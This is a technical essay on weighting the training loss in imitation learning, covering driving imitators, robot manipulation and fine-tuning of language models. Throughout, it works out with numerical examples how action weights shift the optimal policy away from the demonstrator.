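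The best-known confidence weight comes from *focal loss*, which was introduced in computer vision for unbalanced data. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − q)^γ, so an action that the model already predicts well counts for less. With more than two actions, focal loss must move the optimum for at least some demonstrators, because the log loss is the only local proper rule. It also moves the optimum with two actions. With γ = 2, the optimal model gives a probability of about 31% to an action that the demonstrator takes 10% of the time.

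### The car that repeats its last action

An early use of weights in driving addressed what Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) call the *copycat problem* in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. A car waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. The driver repeats the previous action in every frame except one, so an imitator that always repeats the previous action makes only one error on the recording. When the imitator drives, it repeats its own previous action, so once it has stopped at the light it never moves.

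This problem explains why, as researchers had reported for over 15 years, imitators that see past images as well as the current one often have a lower loss, even on held-out recordings, but drive worse. Suppose the driver's action changes in 0.5% of frames, and a copycat has a squared error of 1 on those frames and 0 elsewhere. Its average error is 0.005. A policy that watches the light but has an average error of 0.01 is the better driver, but training will favor the copycat. Giving the frames where the action changes ten times the weight raises the copycat's error to 0.05 and barely changes the other policy's.

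To find where the demonstrator's action changes, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next action from past actions alone, and gave extra weight to frames where its prediction was wrong. These are action weights, because two drivers who see the same green light get different weights if one moves off and the other hesitates. With human demonstrators, they would produce a car that moves off sooner than the people it copies. The demonstrator in the driving experiments was a rule-based program, so there was much less room for such a shift.

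The tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, in its heaviest traffic. An imitator that saw past images completed 33.0% of test episodes when trained with an unweighted loss and 43.4% with a weighted one. The weighted result was about the same as the 42.7% completed by an imitator that saw only the current image. The input also included the car's speed, which was probably most of the useful information in the past images. When the researchers withheld the speed, weighting raised the success rate of the imitator with past images from 25.7% to 36.8%, and the single-image imitator fell to 9.2%.

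In the version without speed, the weighted policy had a lower *unweighted* error than the policy trained to minimize that error, on both training and held-out data. Weights cannot lower the minimum of the unweighted error, so ordinary training must have stopped short of that minimum. Part of the benefit of weighting therefore came from easier optimization rather than a better target.

Other weighting schemes did much worse. Weighting by how rare the action was lowered success from 33.0% to 20.3%, and repeatedly raising the weight of frames that earlier models got wrong lowered it to 3.0%. Wen and colleagues also found that very steep weights on the changes could leave a car unable to stay in its lane.

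Weighting by rarity worked far better for Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*. They trained on only eight routes in the CARLA simulator, dividing the log loss by an estimate of how common the recorded action was in the dataset. In a town that was not in the training data, the driving score rose from 34 to 98 out of 100, and red-light violations fell from 3.1 per kilometer to none. The training and test towns had traffic lights but no other vehicles or pedestrians.

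These are the simplest action weights, but they hardly moved the optimum because the demonstrator was a deterministic program. With human drivers, the same weights could badly distort it. Suppose that over a whole dataset drivers go straight in 90% of decisions, turn right in 6% and turn left in 4%. Dividing the junction's probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) by these frequencies and rescaling to sum to 1 gives (0.08, 0.61, 0.31). The optimal imitator would turn at 92% of such junctions, whereas the drivers turn at 40%.

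### Braking and launching on real roads

In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) weight the loss on recordings of real driving. Their model predicts the car's path over the next five seconds from camera images, the car's motion and the route. In their data, hard braking accounts for about 1.5% of frames and starting from rest for about 2.8%. They compute each frame's weight from the path the driver took next. A frame gets extra weight if, for example, the driver decelerated at more than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second. The weights range from 1 to 15 before they rescale them to average 1, which keeps the weights from acting like a higher learning rate.

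The model predicts the path, so these are action weights. If 30% of drivers brake at a yellow light and braking has a weight of 5, the optimal imitator brakes 68% of the time. Extra weight on speeding up partly offsets this, because some of the other drivers accelerate.

The researchers combined the weights with extra outputs that train the model to report the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line.

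| | Path crosses the line at a red light | Path stops at a green light | Error in speed at the line (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 |
| Extra outputs only | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 |
| Extra outputs and weights | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 |

The weights added nothing to the improvement at red lights. They also don't explain the extra stops at green lights, which were slightly more common without the weights. The researchers did not run this test with weights alone, but in a comparison of predicted positions, the weights alone reduced the average error over three seconds near traffic lights from 0.274 to 0.264 meters. All the tests compared predicted paths with recordings, so the model's own driving never affected the situations it faced.

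### Finding the moments when small errors matter

Braking is rare and important, but many important moments look uneventful. A robot that stacks cubes can recover from a small error while reaching across the table, but not from the same error just before it closes its gripper. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure this sensitivity with a method called SCRIM, in four steps:

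1. They train an ordinary imitator and freeze it.
2. They train an adversary that adds small disturbances to the imitator's actions to make it fail, along with a network that estimates how likely failure is.
3. For each recorded moment, they compute how much the adversary's disturbance raises the estimate of failure when added to the demonstrator's action.
4. They turn these scores into weights and train a new imitator.

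Ciftci and colleagues also prove a bound that motivates the method. If the imitator and the demonstrator are deterministic and the estimate of success varies smoothly with the action, the imitator's regret is at most proportional to its squared error at each moment times that moment's score, plus small corrections. The theorem uses exact scores, and they do not claim that it covers the estimated ones.

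They compared SCRIM with other ways of scoring importance on four simulated tasks. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts.

| Weights | Stacking cubes | Turning a faucet | Inserting a peg | Hammering a nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Closeness to the object | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Smallness of the movement | 41% | 21% | 5% | 69% | 34.0% |
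| Variation in value across random actions | 77% | 44.6% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| Gap between the best and the average action | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |
| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

Performance on the peg task did not improve, which Ciftci and colleagues attribute to the ordinary imitator already being accurate at the critical moments. On a real robot arm, the weights raised success from 14 to 19 of 25 attempts at stacking cubes, and from 14 to 22 of 25 at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. The adversary needed 50 practice attempts for stacking cubes and 150 for hanging the tape.

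SCRIM is meant to produce context weights, and it does when the demonstrator is deterministic. But it scores each moment around the action the demonstrator took, so two people who act differently in the same situation can get different weights. In one pair of recordings, a demonstrator who balanced the cube near the edge of its support got a higher average score than one who placed it in the center. Ciftci and colleagues present this as a way to identify fragile demonstrations, but using the scores as weights would push the imitator toward the fragile placement.

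### Other losses for fine-tuning language models

Several recent proposals apply confidence weights to *fine-tuning*, in which developers train an existing language model further on a smaller set of demonstrations. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study the family

$$\frac{1-q^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where q is the probability of the recorded token. As α approaches 0 this becomes the log loss, and at α = 1 it is 1 − q, the linear score in another form. The gradient is that of the log loss multiplied by q^α, so tokens that the model finds unlikely count for less. They also tried a log loss that ignores every token with a probability below 0.2.

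For α below 1, the optimum is proportional to p^(1/(1−α)), which exaggerates the demonstrator's preferences. For α of 1 or more, the optimal model always outputs the demonstrator's most likely token. The table shows the forecasts that training would converge to for the drivers at the junction, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any forecast.

| Loss | Forecast for drivers with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
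|---|---|
| Log loss | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| Log loss ignoring probabilities below 0.2, starting near p | (0.67, 0.33, 0) |
| (1 − q^α)/α with α = 0.5 | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) |
| 1 − q | (1, 0, 0) |
| DEFT | (1, 0, 0) |
| Focal loss with γ = 2 | (0.49, 0.35, 0.16) |
| GEM with temperature 0.7 | (0.53, 0.32, 0.15) |
| TOFU with γ = 2 and temperature 0.7 | (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) |

Only the log loss has its optimum at the demonstrator, but losses that sharpen the model's predictions can still give better answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on worked solutions and tested it on five sets of problems. It averaged 15.0% accuracy before fine-tuning, 17.0% after training with the log loss, 32.8% with 1 − q and 32.0% with the log loss that ignored unlikely tokens. But on puzzles made of letters drawn in text characters, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 35.2%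 after training with the log loss and none after training with 1 − q.

The models' starting points explain the difference. The mathematics models already gave the recorded solutions an average probability of about 0.8 per token, so the few unlikely tokens may have been mostly quirks of the demonstrator's wording. On the puzzles, the average was about 0.01, so a loss that multiplies the gradient by q barely trains the model. Discarding what the model finds unlikely is useful when the model already knows the task and the developers want correct answers, but it is a bad way to copy a demonstrator whose rare choices matter.

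Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose DEFT in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*. DEFT uses the same family of losses but sets α for each token to the sum of the squared probabilities in the model's forecast. The loss is therefore close to the log loss when the model is uncertain and close to 1 − q when it is confident. They also state a theorem that the true distribution minimizes the expected loss for every member of the family, which is wrong. At α = 0.5, the true forecast for the junction has an expected loss of 0.679, while the forecast (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) has a lower expected loss of 0.644.

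DEFT can end up even further from the demonstrator. A forecast equal to p gives α = 0.46, and the best forecast at that α is (0.76, 0.21, 0.03). That sharper forecast raises α to 0.62, the best forecast at that α is sharper still, and this repeats until the model always goes straight. Fine-tuning usually stops long before this point.

On mathematics, DEFT beat the log loss with all four models tested, and beat 1 − q with two of them. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.0% of the puzzles when trained with DEFT, against 0.8% with the log loss. But Li and colleagues reported 35.2% for the log loss with the same model on the same kind of puzzle. This 34-point difference between the baselines makes the ranking of losses on this task hard to trust.

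Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, have the opposite aim of stopping fine-tuned models from giving much the same answer every time. They tested focal loss and an existing loss called GEM, which they prove is the log loss applied to a sharpened copy of the model's forecast. Because the loss sharpens the copy, the forecast itself ends up flatter than the demonstrator's distribution. Their own loss, TOFU, combines focal loss and GEM.

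Fine-tuning one 12-billion-parameter model with the log loss raised a measure of overlap between its short stories for the same prompt from 11.4 to 22.5. The measure rose to only 16.8 with focal loss and 12.7 with TOFU. An AI judge scored the quality of the stories at 4.8 out of 5 with the log loss and 4.6 with TOFU. On one set of mathematics problems, a model fine-tuned with TOFU solved more problems at least once in several attempts (39.3% against 34.2%), though its average success rate was slightly lower.

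The log loss may not be at fault for the reduced variety. If the answers in the fine-tuning data vary less than the original model's, an accurate imitator's answers should vary less too. Klypa and Cherednichenko instead argue that the models neglect rare patterns in the data and forget earlier training, both of which would be errors short of the optimum. Comparing the variety of the models' answers with that of the demonstrations would distinguish the two explanations, but their experiments do not do this.

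### When the importance score is wrong

Choosing an importance score requires some of the work of specifying a reward, which imitation learning otherwise avoids, and the score can be wrong in the same ways as any proxy. SCRIM requires a record of whether each practice attempt succeeded. In driving, someone has to decide that braking matters more than smooth steering.

With context weights, the optimal imitator still does only what the demonstrator does even if the score is wrong, but the remaining errors can fall in the wrong places. This can badly hurt performance. Weighting by closeness to the object gave an average success rate of 2%, probably because it left the robot too little training on how to reach the object. With action weights, a wrong score changes the target, and collecting more data does not correct the mistake.

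Estimated scores can also be too noisy to help. Ciftci and colleagues let the adversary disturb the robot only at the moments with the highest scores. For stacking cubes, this lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for the same number of disturbances at random moments. When they stopped training the adversary and its failure estimates halfway, disturbances at high-scoring moments did no more damage than random ones on three of the four tasks.

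Collecting more demonstrations of critical contexts affects the optimum in the same way as weighting those contexts, because it changes how often a context occurs but not what the demonstrator does there. It also adds information, which weighting cannot do. Giving one emergency 1,000 times the weight of each of 99,999 ordinary decisions makes the average loss as noisy as that of about 9,300 equally weighted decisions, and the training data still contain only one emergency.

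Developers have to choose the extra recordings by the situation, not by the demonstrator's response. Suppose a fleet of cars saves additional clips whenever a driver brakes hard. At a yellow light where 30 of 100 drivers brake, 70 extra clips of braking would mean that 100 of the 170 clips show braking, and the optimal imitator would brake 59% of the time. If the cars instead saved extra clips at every yellow light, whether or not the driver braked, the optimal imitator would still brake 30% of the time.
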